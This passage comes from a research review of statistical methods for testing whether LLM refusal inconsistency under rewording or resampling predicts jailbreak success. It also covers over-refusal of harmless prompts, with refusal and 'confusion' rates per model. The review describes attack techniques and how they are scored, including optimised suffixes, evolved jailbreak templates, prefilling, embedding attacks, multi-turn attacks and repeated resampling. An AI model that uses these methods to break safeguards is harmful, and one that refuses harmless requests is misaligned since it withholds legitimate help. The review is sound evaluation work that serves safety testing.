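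Heverin started only from prompts that the models had refused, so the test could detect changes towards compliance but not towards refusal. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, most of the statistically reliable effects of rewording made refusal more likely. Starting from refusals will therefore make rewording look more useful to an attacker than it is on average.

Heverin also sent each rewording once and didn't repeat the original prompt for comparison, so some of the escapes might have happened if the original prompt had been resent unchanged. At temperature 1, Larsen's four models flipped on 13 to 24% of requests across only five repeats of identical wording. Larsen's models are smaller than GPT-4o, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-4o's 28% flip rate over 25 different wordings doesn't show that wording was responsible.

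### Rewording harmless requests

Anonto and colleagues built ParaGuard, their set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, from 2,000 prompts in three public benchmarks. They generated five rewordings of each prompt by replacing words, changing the level of formality, making keywords softer or harsher, or rewriting the whole prompt. Each rewording then had to pass three automatic checks:

- Its meaning had to be close enough to the original. A small language model converted both prompts into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, had to be at least 0.60.
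- Its characters could overlap with the original's by at most 90%, to exclude trivial edits.
- Its average risk score from three moderation programs had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70, which kept prompts that look somewhat risky.

They ran every prompt at temperature 0 and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't". For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and calculated a confusion score. The score combines three differences between the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours: the model's internal representations of the words, the probabilities it gives them, and how predictable the whole prompt is to the model. The confusion rate is the share of refusals that score at least 0.75.

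| Model | Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused equally often, but their confusion rates differed by a factor of about 100. The confusion rate therefore captures something the refusal rate doesn't, but that may not be consistency. The accepted neighbours come from the whole collection, so the score doesn't check whether the model accepted another wording of the same request. The score also rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, so a refused prompt with no close match among the accepted ones can score higher than one whose near-identical paraphrase was accepted.

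Mistral 7B's highest confusion rate, 64%, was in a group of prompts that share many characters with the original but differ most from it in meaning. This gives some reason for concern, but the group contained only about 14 refusals, so the figure is very uncertain. A plain flip rate within each cluster of paraphrases would be easier to interpret, and ParaGuard's design would allow one.

### Rewording questions that don't involve refusal

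On ordinary tasks, paraphrasing lowers accuracy less than surface noise such as typos. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and tested eight models. They grouped the alterations by type and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each group. Word-level changes such as typos lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 9 points. Adding characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 22 points and GPT-5's by less than one. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models, and by 5.7 points for GPT-5.

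GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If so, machine-written paraphrases are among the mildest tests of consistency. A model could answer them consistently and still be sensitive to the random letter changes that Feng and colleagues used as an attack.

Rewording has given noisier results on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An exploratory test of 14 models in July 2026 used two or three base prompts for each property. Each model answered each base prompt 20 times and each of its 26 variations four times. For sycophancy, rewording changed almost every model's scores more than repeating the same prompt did, but the difference was less clear for honesty and persuasion. More capable models weren't consistently steadier, and larger changes in wording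 didn't consistently have larger effects. The main exception was hypothetical phrasing, which increased sycophancy, especially in the less capable models. Even that result may not generalise, because the test used so few base prompts.

### Separating wording from chance

Repeating the original prompt, as in that test, lets a tester separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance. For refusals, suppose the tester sends each request in several wordings and samples each wording several times. On average, two responses to different wordings of a request disagree at least as often as two responses to the same wording, and the excess equals twice the variance of p between wordings.

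Suppose two responses to the same wording of a request disagree 10% of the time, and two responses to different wordings of that request disagree 16% of the time. Wording then accounts for (16 − 10)/16, or about 38%, of the variation within requests, and random sampling accounts for the rest.

Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in correctness to changes in the prompt for most open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They describe these figures as upper bounds because they ran each variant only once, and some answers might have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

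Repeats also make comparisons between models more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in benchmark scores into random variation in a model's answers and variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the first, but that is usually the larger source of noise when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that a simple comparison of two models can detect is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

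### Errors by the judge

Judge errors inflate the flip rate much as they inflate ASR@N, because one wrong label is enough to produce a flip. If a judge randomly mislabelled 1% of refusals, a model that always refused would appear to flip on 18% of requests with 20 responses each, which is about the rate Larsen measured for Gemma.

When a model in Larsen's data gave exactly the same text five times at temperature 0, any difference in the labels must have come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama (0.2%) and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 (5.8%). Its random errors were therefore negligible for Llama but noticeable for Qwen 2.5, so comparing the two models' flip rates would also compare how often the judge erred on each.

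Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the responses of these two models. The judges agreed on 89% of labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was lower, at 0.62, because most responses were obvious refusals on which any two judges would agree. When Larsen counted only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models together fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judges tend to disagree about borderline responses, so this filter probably removes some real variation too, and the drop can't be attributed to judge error alone.

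The treatment of partial compliance has an even larger effect. Across all four models, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. More than half of the flips therefore disappear if only full compliance matters.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of its randomness, though it can still be consistently wrong. Monteuuis and colleagues found that, at this setting, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one made no difference to the attack success rate. At a judge temperature of 1, the same requirement cut the measured success rate of one multi-turn attack to 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0. They used only ten prompts, so these effect sizes are rough.

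The judge's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful responses, even at temperature 0. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and changing only the phrasing shifted the rate by up to 20 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2 points.

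These shifts directly affect measures of inconsistency. Variance within requests can be no larger than the total variance, P(1−P), where P is the compliance rate. This limit is 0.12 at a compliance rate of 13.3% and 0.23 at 37.5%. Changing the judge's instructions could therefore roughly double the maximum inconsistency that could be measured, even if the model's responses stayed the same.

Most of the disagreement in Zhang's experiment came from copyright requests. The harmful-response rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang attributes this to room for reasonable disagreement about whether, say, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Larsen's unstable requests were also concentrated in copyright, so some of that instability may reflect the same ambiguity. Reporting copyright results separately would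 be an easy way to improve both kinds of test.

### Judging attacks and judging ordinary answers

Responses to attacks are harder to label than most responses to plain requests, because attacks can produce garbled text or answers that only sound harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models. The prompts included direct requests and four kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance.

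Judges may still be useful for consistency tests despite that result, because the sample contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that are easiest to label. But flagged responses determine an ASR, and the human labellers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random changes had the highest ASR before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

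Human labels contain errors too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined human ratings collected for training language models. Removing the annotators who rated most inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Human labelling is a better standard than a single automated judge, but a tester should still measure how often labellers agree with one another and with their own earlier labels.

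On ordinary tasks, poor scoring can account for most of the apparent sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded templates. Conventional scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options or looks for an answer in a fixed format, so it often marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 with a language model as judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

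Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their human check supports this for average scores but much less for individual questions. People marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and on 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Accuracy stayed almost constant across templates because gains and losses cancelled out. Similarly, the refusal rates measured by Zhou and colleagues did not show flips on individual requests, even though such flips matter to an attacker who wants one particular harmful answer.

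The remedy doesn't transfer easily to refusals either. The judges in this study were given the correct answer, whereas a safety judge must decide what counts as harmful help. The lesson about rigid scoring does apply to refusals. ParaGuard's rule counts any response containing "can't" as a refusal, even a helpful answer that tells the user what they can't do. Different wordings of a request may lead a model to use such phrases more or less often, and the rule would count that as a change of decision.

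### Paraphrases that change the request

A consistency test assumes that the right decision is the same for every variant. ParaGuard's similarity threshold of 0.60 is too loose to guarantee this, because similarity scores of this kind depend strongly on topic, and two prompts on the same topic can be requests for opposite things. For example, "How can I tell whether my partner is reading my messages?" and "How can I read my partner's messages without being noticed?" have many words in common. A model could sensibly answer the first and refuse the second, but a test that counted them as paraphrases would record a contradiction.

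Loose paraphrases add bias as well as noise, because they penalise models that distinguish carefully between similar requests and favour models that refuse or accept everything on a topic. A test built from them could make a well-trained model look less consistent than a crude one, and so weaken or reverse the measured link between inconsistency and vulnerability.

Some of Heverin's rewordings have a similar problem. One style changes the amount of detail requested, and another asks for a conceptual description instead of a concrete product. A model that refuses to write a ransom note may reasonably explain what such notes usually contain. Heverin counts such substantive information as partial compliance because it could still help a criminal. That may be right for a safety test, but partial compliance here isn't evidence that the model decided differently about the same request.

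*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a stricter definition, grading rewordings by what they keep from the original. At the strictest level, the new text must contain exactly the same entities, events and actions. At the next level it may drop one of them, and at the loosest level it may drop any number. A tester could use only the strictest level to measure inconsistency, and the looser ones to check whether the model's decisions change when they should.

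Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. A language model checked 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark, and three experts checked smaller samples of the riskiest types. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Harmful requests have no answer key, but reviewers could decide whether the developer's policy calls for the same response to both wordings. They should decide before seeing any model's responses, so that the responses don't influence them.

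### How error hides a real link

Random error in either measure makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The size of the effect depends on each measure's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between the items. It can be estimated by running the whole test twice and correlating the results. If the errors in the two measures are independent of each other and of the true scores, then

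observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this relation in 1904. It follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent errors leave the covariance unchanged on average, because they don't rise and fall together. But they add variance to each measure, which increases the standard deviations and so reduces the correlation.

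Suppose inconsistency and attack success have a true correlation of 0.8 across models. If the consistency test has a reliability of 0.6 and the attack test 0.8, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.55. Measurement error could therefore make inconsistency look like a mediocre predictor. Averaging four independent runs of the consistency test would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 0.86 and the expected correlation to 0.66.

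Larsen's results give a rough idea of how many requests a consistency test needs. The four models' flip rates have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, and with 876 requests the sampling error of each rate is about 1.5 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.89. With only 50 randomly chosen requests per model, the sampling error would be about 6 points and the reliability about 0.31. A true correlation of 0.8 with an attack test of reliability 0.8 would then appear as about 0.40. Sending every model the same 50 requests would help, because the models would share much of the error from an unusually easy or hard selection. Four models are far too few to estimate the real spread well, but the calculation shows why a test with a few dozen requests may miss a strong link.

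Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This estimates how strongly scores on the consistency and attack tests would correlate if both tests were free of measurement error. The correction doesn't make the existing test any more accurate, so someone choosing between two models on the basis of one noisy consistency score still gets only the predictive power of that score.

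Errors can strengthen a correlation as well as weaken it if the same judge labels both tests, because its mistakes may affect both in the same direction. For example, if the judge labels one model's style of refusal as partial compliance, it could raise both that model's flip rate and its ASR. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 would show a correlation of about 0.14 if their true values were uncorrelated but their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

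Using a different judge for each test reduces this risk but may not remove it, because automated judges tend to mislabel the same responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges had mislabelled a response, the remaining judge was also wrong at least 70% of the time. Human labels for a sample from each test would show whether the errors are correlated.

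## Comparing models: do cheap tests rank them as attacks do?

A company choosing between models wants to know which one attackers will break least often, preferably without running the attacks. Sending each model plain harmful requests, once each, can rank the models in roughly the same order as attacks would. But this test measures how often a model complies, not how much its decisions vary, and there is much less evidence on whether inconsistency can also rank models this way.

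### Plain requests as a substitute for attacks

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues looked for tests that could replace full attacks and use less compute. They combined six published attacks and ran them on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. Three of the attacks use search or a trained model to find text that, when added to the end of a request, makes the target more likely to comply. The others evolve jailbreak prompts over many rounds, have a second language model revise its attempts using the target's replies, or insert the request into templates written by people. The six attacks produced 727 prompts per request for each model, or more than seven million in total. The combined attack counted as successful on a request if any of the 727 prompts led to a response that two automated judges both labelled harmful.

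The researchers compared this attack success rate with the results of three cheaper tests:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and takes one response at temperature 0.
- Prefilling also leaves the request unchanged, but writes the first few words of the model's response for it, in an agreeable tone, and lets the model continue.
- An embedding attack alters the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's parameters.

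The six attacks together took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on a high-end graphics processor. The embedding attack took about five seconds, and the other two tests took about one second.

Of the three tests, direct prompting gave the ranking closest to the full attack's. Across model families, its rank correlation with the attack was 0.94, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the other two. Kendall's tau, which compares models two at a time, was 0.83, so direct prompting and the attack put more than nine in ten pairs of models in the same order.

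Direct prompting was much worse at forecasting the attack success rate itself. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of the plain requests, and the full attack succeeded nearly every time against the models that complied more often, so a straight line fits the data badly. Repeated attempts alone would produce this pattern, because an attacker with many attempts gains little from a higher chance of success per attempt once that chance exceeds a few percent. Attack success can therefore vary widely among models with similarly low compliance rates, but it barely varies among models with higher ones. Direct prompting still ranks the models well because attack success keeps rising with compliance, even if only slightly at the higher rates.

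Low compliance rates also explain why direct prompting needs many prompts. A model that complies with 1% of requests has about a 60% chance of refusing every request in a random sample of 50, but only a 5% chance in a sample of 300. If several models score zero, the tester can't rank them against each other. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting gave the best rankings with 50 or more prompts, and the embedding attack with fewer. They expect direct prompting to need more prompts as models become more robust.

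Comparing the best-defended models by direct prompting may already take an impractical number of requests. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four frontier models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A model that complies with one plain request in a thousand has about a three in four chance of refusing every request in a random sample of 300. If all four models refuse plain requests that reliably, direct prompting could easily miss a more than fortyfold difference in the cost of attack.

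### What the correlation of 0.94 rests on

Direct prompting, as Beyer and colleagues used it, takes one response to one wording of each request, so it can't show whether a model's decision changes with the wording. It estimates the average compliance rate, which is the predictor that an inconsistency measure has to beat. If the 0.94 correlation is right, compliance with plain requests accounts for about 88% of the variation in the models' ranks under attack (0.94 squared). Inconsistency would have to explain part of the remaining 12%, some of which is measurement error.

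The 0.94 is probably too high for most practical choices between models, partly because the models in the sample are related. The paper's appendix lists 24 named models, six of them in the Mistral 7B family, and 12 checkpoints of one Llama 3 model, saved as the researchers trained it to resist attacks. (These add up to 36 models, not 33, and the paper doesn't state how many it used to calculate the 0.94.) This training tends to lower compliance with plain requests and attack prompts together, so the 12 checkpoints provide little more evidence than one or two would about how unrelated models compare. Models built on the same base also share weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works reliably on one model works more often on models with the same base than on others.

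The sample also covers an unusually wide range, from models specially trained to resist attacks to models tuned mainly for capability. Large differences are easy to rank, so a wide range raises the correlation. If the relation were a straight line with a fixed amount of scatter around it, halving the spread of compliance rates would lower a correlation of 0.94 to 0.81, and a second halving would lower it to 0.57. Someone choosing among three well-defended commercial models is likely to face a range at least that narrow.

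### Sampling the attack test

A tester can also run a small part of the attack test instead of a different test. Helm and colleagues studied this with 82 models from 24 providers, 79 of which had results complete enough for prediction. They sent each model 2,622 attack prompts, one time per prompt. Each prompt was the final message of a longer jailbreak conversation, sent without the earlier messages.

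The method places models on a map. A small language model converts each response into a list of numbers, and two models are close together on the map if their responses to the same prompts have similar numbers. The method predicts a new model's attack success rate from its position and the known rates of the models already on the map. A combined predictor takes a weighted average of this prediction and the share of test prompts that succeeded against the new model, with weights derived from the models already tested.

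Helm and colleagues used the combined predictor to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0.25 for random guessing. It scored 0.84 with 10 test prompts per model and 0.94 with 50, which is about 2% of the full test.

Much of this success comes from sampling the attacks. The combined predictor's average error was lower than that of the sampled success rate alone by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 points with 10, and 0.3 points with 50. The predictor gave the sampled rate 17% of the weight with one prompt and 84% with 50. A success rate based on five random prompts can have a standard error of 22 points, so information about similar models helps a great deal. With 50 prompts the standard error is at most 7 points, so that information has little left to correct.

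Harmless prompts were about as useful for placing models on the map as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues built a separate map from each category of prompt and used it to predict attack success in every category. Prompts about adult content gave the lowest errors, and the harmless prompts ranked near the middle of the harmful categories. Most categories also gave better predictions than the average attack success of other models from the same provider, so the map reflects more than who made a model. However, the harmless prompts came from the same jailbreak collection as the rest, and GPT-4o had classified them as harmless, so they may not resemble everyday questions. The result is encouraging for testers who want to avoid harmful material. But the maps were based on the content of responses, not on how often a model's decisions changed, so the result doesn't show that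 inconsistency on harmless prompts predicts attack success.

Helm and colleagues' main judge checked responses for refusal phrases, a method that greatly inflated one attack's success rate in work by Nguyen and colleagues. When Helm and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses to 493 of the prompts, the success rates fell, but the two judges' rankings of the 79 models correlated at 0.87. A lenient judge may therefore distort a ranking of models less than it distorts an estimate of any one model's vulnerability.

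Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. In *Proprietary Problems*, the security vendor Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 points. A ranking of models is therefore valid only for the settings in which they were tested.

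### Attacks that change the order

Other comparisons give less support to the idea that cheap tests rank models as attacks do. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that adding jailbreaks reshuffled the safety rankings from direct prompting. Llama models that had looked robust became several times to orders of magnitude more likely to give harmful responses. Claude models held up well, and in some cases gave fewer harmful responses with jailbreaks than without them.

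A large change in attack success rates need not change how models rank. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single-turn attacks, which consist of one message, and multi-turn attacks, which are spread over several. The two success rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.10% to 73.35%, so GPT-5.4 had the lower rate in both tests. Amazon's Nova Lite, however, was more vulnerable than Gemini 3 Pro to single-turn attacks and less vulnerable to multi-turn ones. Its rate was 34.74 points lower under multi-turn attack, so it must have been at least 34.74% under single-turn attack and at most 65.26% under multi-turn attack.

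Optimised attacks can have the same effect. *JailBound* (2026) describes attacks optimised separately against each of several open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. Before optimisation, Vicuna was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 39.6%. After optimisation, OpenChat was the most vulnerable, with 74.8% in one setting, compared with 54.0% for Vicuna. But Mistral, Zephyr and Vicuna kept their order, with rates of 24.1%, 35.2% and 39.6% before optimisation and average rates of 42.5%, 44.8% and 46.8% afterwards. The gap between the most and least vulnerable of the three shrank from 15.5 points to 4.3, so their order could easily reverse by chance.

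In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the effect of attacks depended heavily on the type of model. For the three smaller models, the share of unsafe responses rose by about 21 points on average. For three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) it fell. A small and a large model with the same unsafe-response rate on plain requests could therefore end up more than 20 points apart under attack. Some of the difference may come from the judges, which wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled sample. (The error rate must be lower in the benchmark as a whole, where the judges flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks.)

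A difference in how success was measured may explain these conflicts with Beyer and colleagues' result. Beyer and colleagues counted a success if any of 727 prompts worked, so their measure reflects the strongest of many attacks on each model. The success of a single type of attack depends more on whether the model has a specific weakness or was trained to resist that attack. Plain compliance may therefore be a better predictor of how a model withstands a broad mixture of attacks than of how it withstands any one of them.

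### Stability and refusal can point in opposite directions

If compliance leaves some of the ranking unexplained, inconsistency might fill the gap. Yet in Larsen's data, with 20 responses per request, the steadier models tended to refuse less often:

| Model | Flip rate (95% interval) | Share of responses that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% (16.0 to 21.1) | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% (23.4 to 29.3) | 81.3% |
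| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% (24.4 to 30.3) | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% (24.9 to 30.8) | 92.5% |

Across the four models, those with higher flip rates also tend to have higher refusal rates (rank correlation 0.8). Beyer and colleagues found that refusing plain requests predicts resistance to attack. If that holds for these models, Gemma, the most consistent of the four, would also be the most vulnerable to attack.

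The same figures also suggest how inconsistency could add information. Every request that flipped must have received at least one response that wasn't a full refusal. Only 7.5% of Qwen3's responses weren't full refusals, yet at least 27.7% of requests received one within 20 tries, nearly four times that share. For Gemma, the share rose from 21.5% of responses to at most about 40% of requests (the 18.4% that flipped plus at most 21.5% that it never refused), so it less than doubled. Repetition helps an attacker far more against Qwen3 than its refusal rate suggests, perhaps enough to make the two models equally weak. However, most of Qwen3's responses that weren't full refusals were partial answers. It complied fully about 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemma.

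Larsen didn't test attacks. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of pressure and compared models' refusals with their later resistance. They asked seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and recorded how often each model refused. In a new session, they asked the same model the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument for the wrong answer and asked again.

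| Model | Refused to write the wrong argument | Abandoned its correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.1% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.3% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 13.1% | 18.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B refused most often but almost always gave in later, while GPT-5.1 hardly ever refused and gave in about a quarter of the time. The rank correlation between refusal rate and rate of giving in is 0.61, so models that refused more tended, if anything, to resist less. But the task was to write an argument for a wrong exam answer, which is harmless, so a model that refused may have misunderstood the task rather than shown good safety training. This is a reason not to treat refusal in one setting as a sign of firmness in another, but it doesn't conflict with Beyer and colleagues'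 finding about harmful requests.

The same experiment provides some evidence that instability under mild pressure predicts instability under strong pressure. Nikeghbal and colleagues also built a harder test by selecting, for each question, the argument that had changed the most models' answers. The seven models' rankings by how often they gave in to their own arguments and by how often they gave in to the selected ones had a correlation of 0.89. When models faced one another's arguments, which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in how often they gave in, and which model wrote the argument explained 12%. However, both tests used the same kind of pressure, and the selection of the harder arguments depended on the same models' answers. A casual paraphrase and an optimised jailbreak have much less in common than these two tests do.

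### What a few models can establish

A correlation across models has a margin of error that depends mainly on the number of models, however many prompts each one receives. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For n independent models, the 95% interval for z extends 1.96/√(n−3) on either side, and reversing the conversion gives an interval for r:

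| Number of models | If the observed correlation is 0.5 | If it is 0.8 | If it is 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.89 to 0.99 | −0.70 to over 0.99 | −0.22 to over 0.99 |
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 | 0.12 to 0.97 | 0.64 to 0.99 |
| 33 | 0.19 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| 79 | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

The intervals are rough for very small samples and slightly too narrow for rank correlations. Even so, Larsen's correlation of 0.8 between flip rate and refusal rate is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and 4 of those would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. Perfect agreement would happen by chance one time in 24, or one in 12 if a perfect reversal also counted as a finding. No ranking of four models can therefore reach the usual 5% threshold for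 significance in a two-sided test.

The more consistent of two models doesn't always refuse more requests. The intervals for Gemma's and Qwen3's flip rates don't overlap, yet the more consistent of the two has a refusal rate 14 points lower on the same 876 requests. Data from four models can't show whether this pair is typical.

Beyer and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 has an interval from 0.88 to 0.97 if their 33 models count as independent. The cross-family comparison covers only six model families, however, and if each family counts as one observation, the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.99. The appropriate interval is probably between these two in width. Direct prompting therefore almost certainly has some value for ranking models, but its accuracy is less certain than the number of models suggests.

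### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have correlated paraphrase flip rates with attack success across models while holding the compliance rate fixed. Several come close. Larsen measured inconsistency and compliance but ran no attacks. Beyer and colleagues measured compliance and attack success but collected only one response to each plain request. Anonto and colleagues measured inconsistency across paraphrases of harmless prompts, and note that studies of jailbreak defences usually ignore such inconsistency. MLCommons, the benchmarking group behind Maple and colleagues' work, ran an earlier version of its test on 39 models, none of which scored as well under attack as on plain prompts. That sample would be large enough to be useful, but MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* omits the models' names, so outsiders can't match the results with consistency scores.

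A regression with one data point per model would fill the gap:

logit(ASR) = a + b · logit(P) + c · W + error

Here P is the model's average compliance rate on plain harmful requests, and logit(x) = ln[x/(1−x)]. The logit spreads out rates near 0 and 1, which should straighten some of the bend that Beyer and colleagues found. (Observed rates of exactly 0 or 1 need a small correction, because their logits are infinite.) W is the share of the variance in compliance that lies within requests:

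W = average of p(1−p) over requests, divided by P(1−P)

A raw flip rate would be a poor choice for W, because it tends to rise with the compliance rate. If the coefficient c is reliably above zero, then among models that comply equally often with plain requests, the less consistent ones are more vulnerable. Probability theory implies a positive c for attacks that keep trying random variants, but not for optimised attacks, so researchers should run a separate regression for each kind.

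Without this control, a strong correlation can be almost meaningless. Suppose attack success has a correlation of 0.94 with compliance and 0.8 with inconsistency, and inconsistency has a correlation of 0.8 with compliance. The correlation between attack success and inconsistency with compliance held fixed, called the partial correlation, is then

(0.8 − 0.94 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.8²)] ≈ 0.23

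Even if inconsistency added nothing, its plain correlation with attack success would be 0.94 × 0.8, or about 0.75. A researcher who reported only the 0.8 would seem to have found an excellent predictor.

To measure p, researchers could send each model 200 harmful requests in five wordings and collect five responses to each wording. With k responses to a request and an observed compliance rate p̂, p̂(1−p̂) slightly underestimates p(1−p) on average. If the responses are independent draws, multiplying by k/(k−1) corrects this. The attack test should use different requests and a different judge, so that shared errors can't create a correlation. Every model should have the same system prompt and comparable settings. Researchers should then fit the regression on all model families but one, once with W and once without, using the same number of responses each time. They should compare the two fits'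 errors in predicting the remaining family, and repeat this for each family.

This design would be feasible, since it needs 5,000 responses per model, or 160,000 for 32 models, in addition to the attacks. By comparison, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) describes tests of 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques, which took 4.6 million calls.

The harder problem is finding enough unrelated models. With 32 independent models, the regression would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.5. Detecting one of 0.23 with the same probability would take nearly 150 models. The 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* come from only thirteen families. If models in the same family behave almost identically, a study using these 32 could reliably detect only a partial correlation above about 0.7.

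## Comparing requests and attacks within a model

The shortage of unrelated models doesn't limit a study of a single model, because each request is a data point. If attacks succeed on the requests that the model refuses in some phrasings but not others, developers could use an inexpensive consistency test to decide where to concentrate their attack testing, even if the test couldn't rank models by vulnerability.

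### Wavering on plain requests

Larsen attributes the link between steadier decisions and lower compliance within each model (rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70) to wavering on borderline requests.

Part of this correlation follows from how stability is calculated. Larsen's stability score is the share of a request's responses that match the majority, so when the model usually refuses a request, each compliant response lowers the score. If every response were either a refusal or full compliance, and the model refused every request more than half the time, the rank correlation would be exactly −1. The observed correlations are weaker because partial answers lower stability without raising compliance, and because stability rises again on requests where the model usually complies.

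The correlation contains some information, because it would vanish if a model always complied with a few requests and always refused the rest. The requests that Larsen's models comply with tend to be ones they also sometimes refuse. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced any full compliance in 20 tries. For half of those, an attacker repeating the plain request would need, on average, about two attempts or fewer. But a request with a 1% compliance rate has an 82% chance of producing no compliance in 20 tries, so the 454 leave out most of the requests that would succeed only after many attempts.

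Surface features of a request only weakly predicted its stability. Requests with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable (correlation 0.18), and those with several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). Without attack results, these data can't show whether the unstable requests are also the easiest to jailbreak, which depends on why a model's behaviour changes under paraphrase.

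### The threshold account

One explanation connects wavering and jailbreaks through a single internal quantity:

1. As the model processes a prompt, it forms an internal signal of how harmful the request is.
2. It refuses if the signal is above a cut-off and complies if it is below.
3. Rewording and random sampling move the signal up or down slightly.
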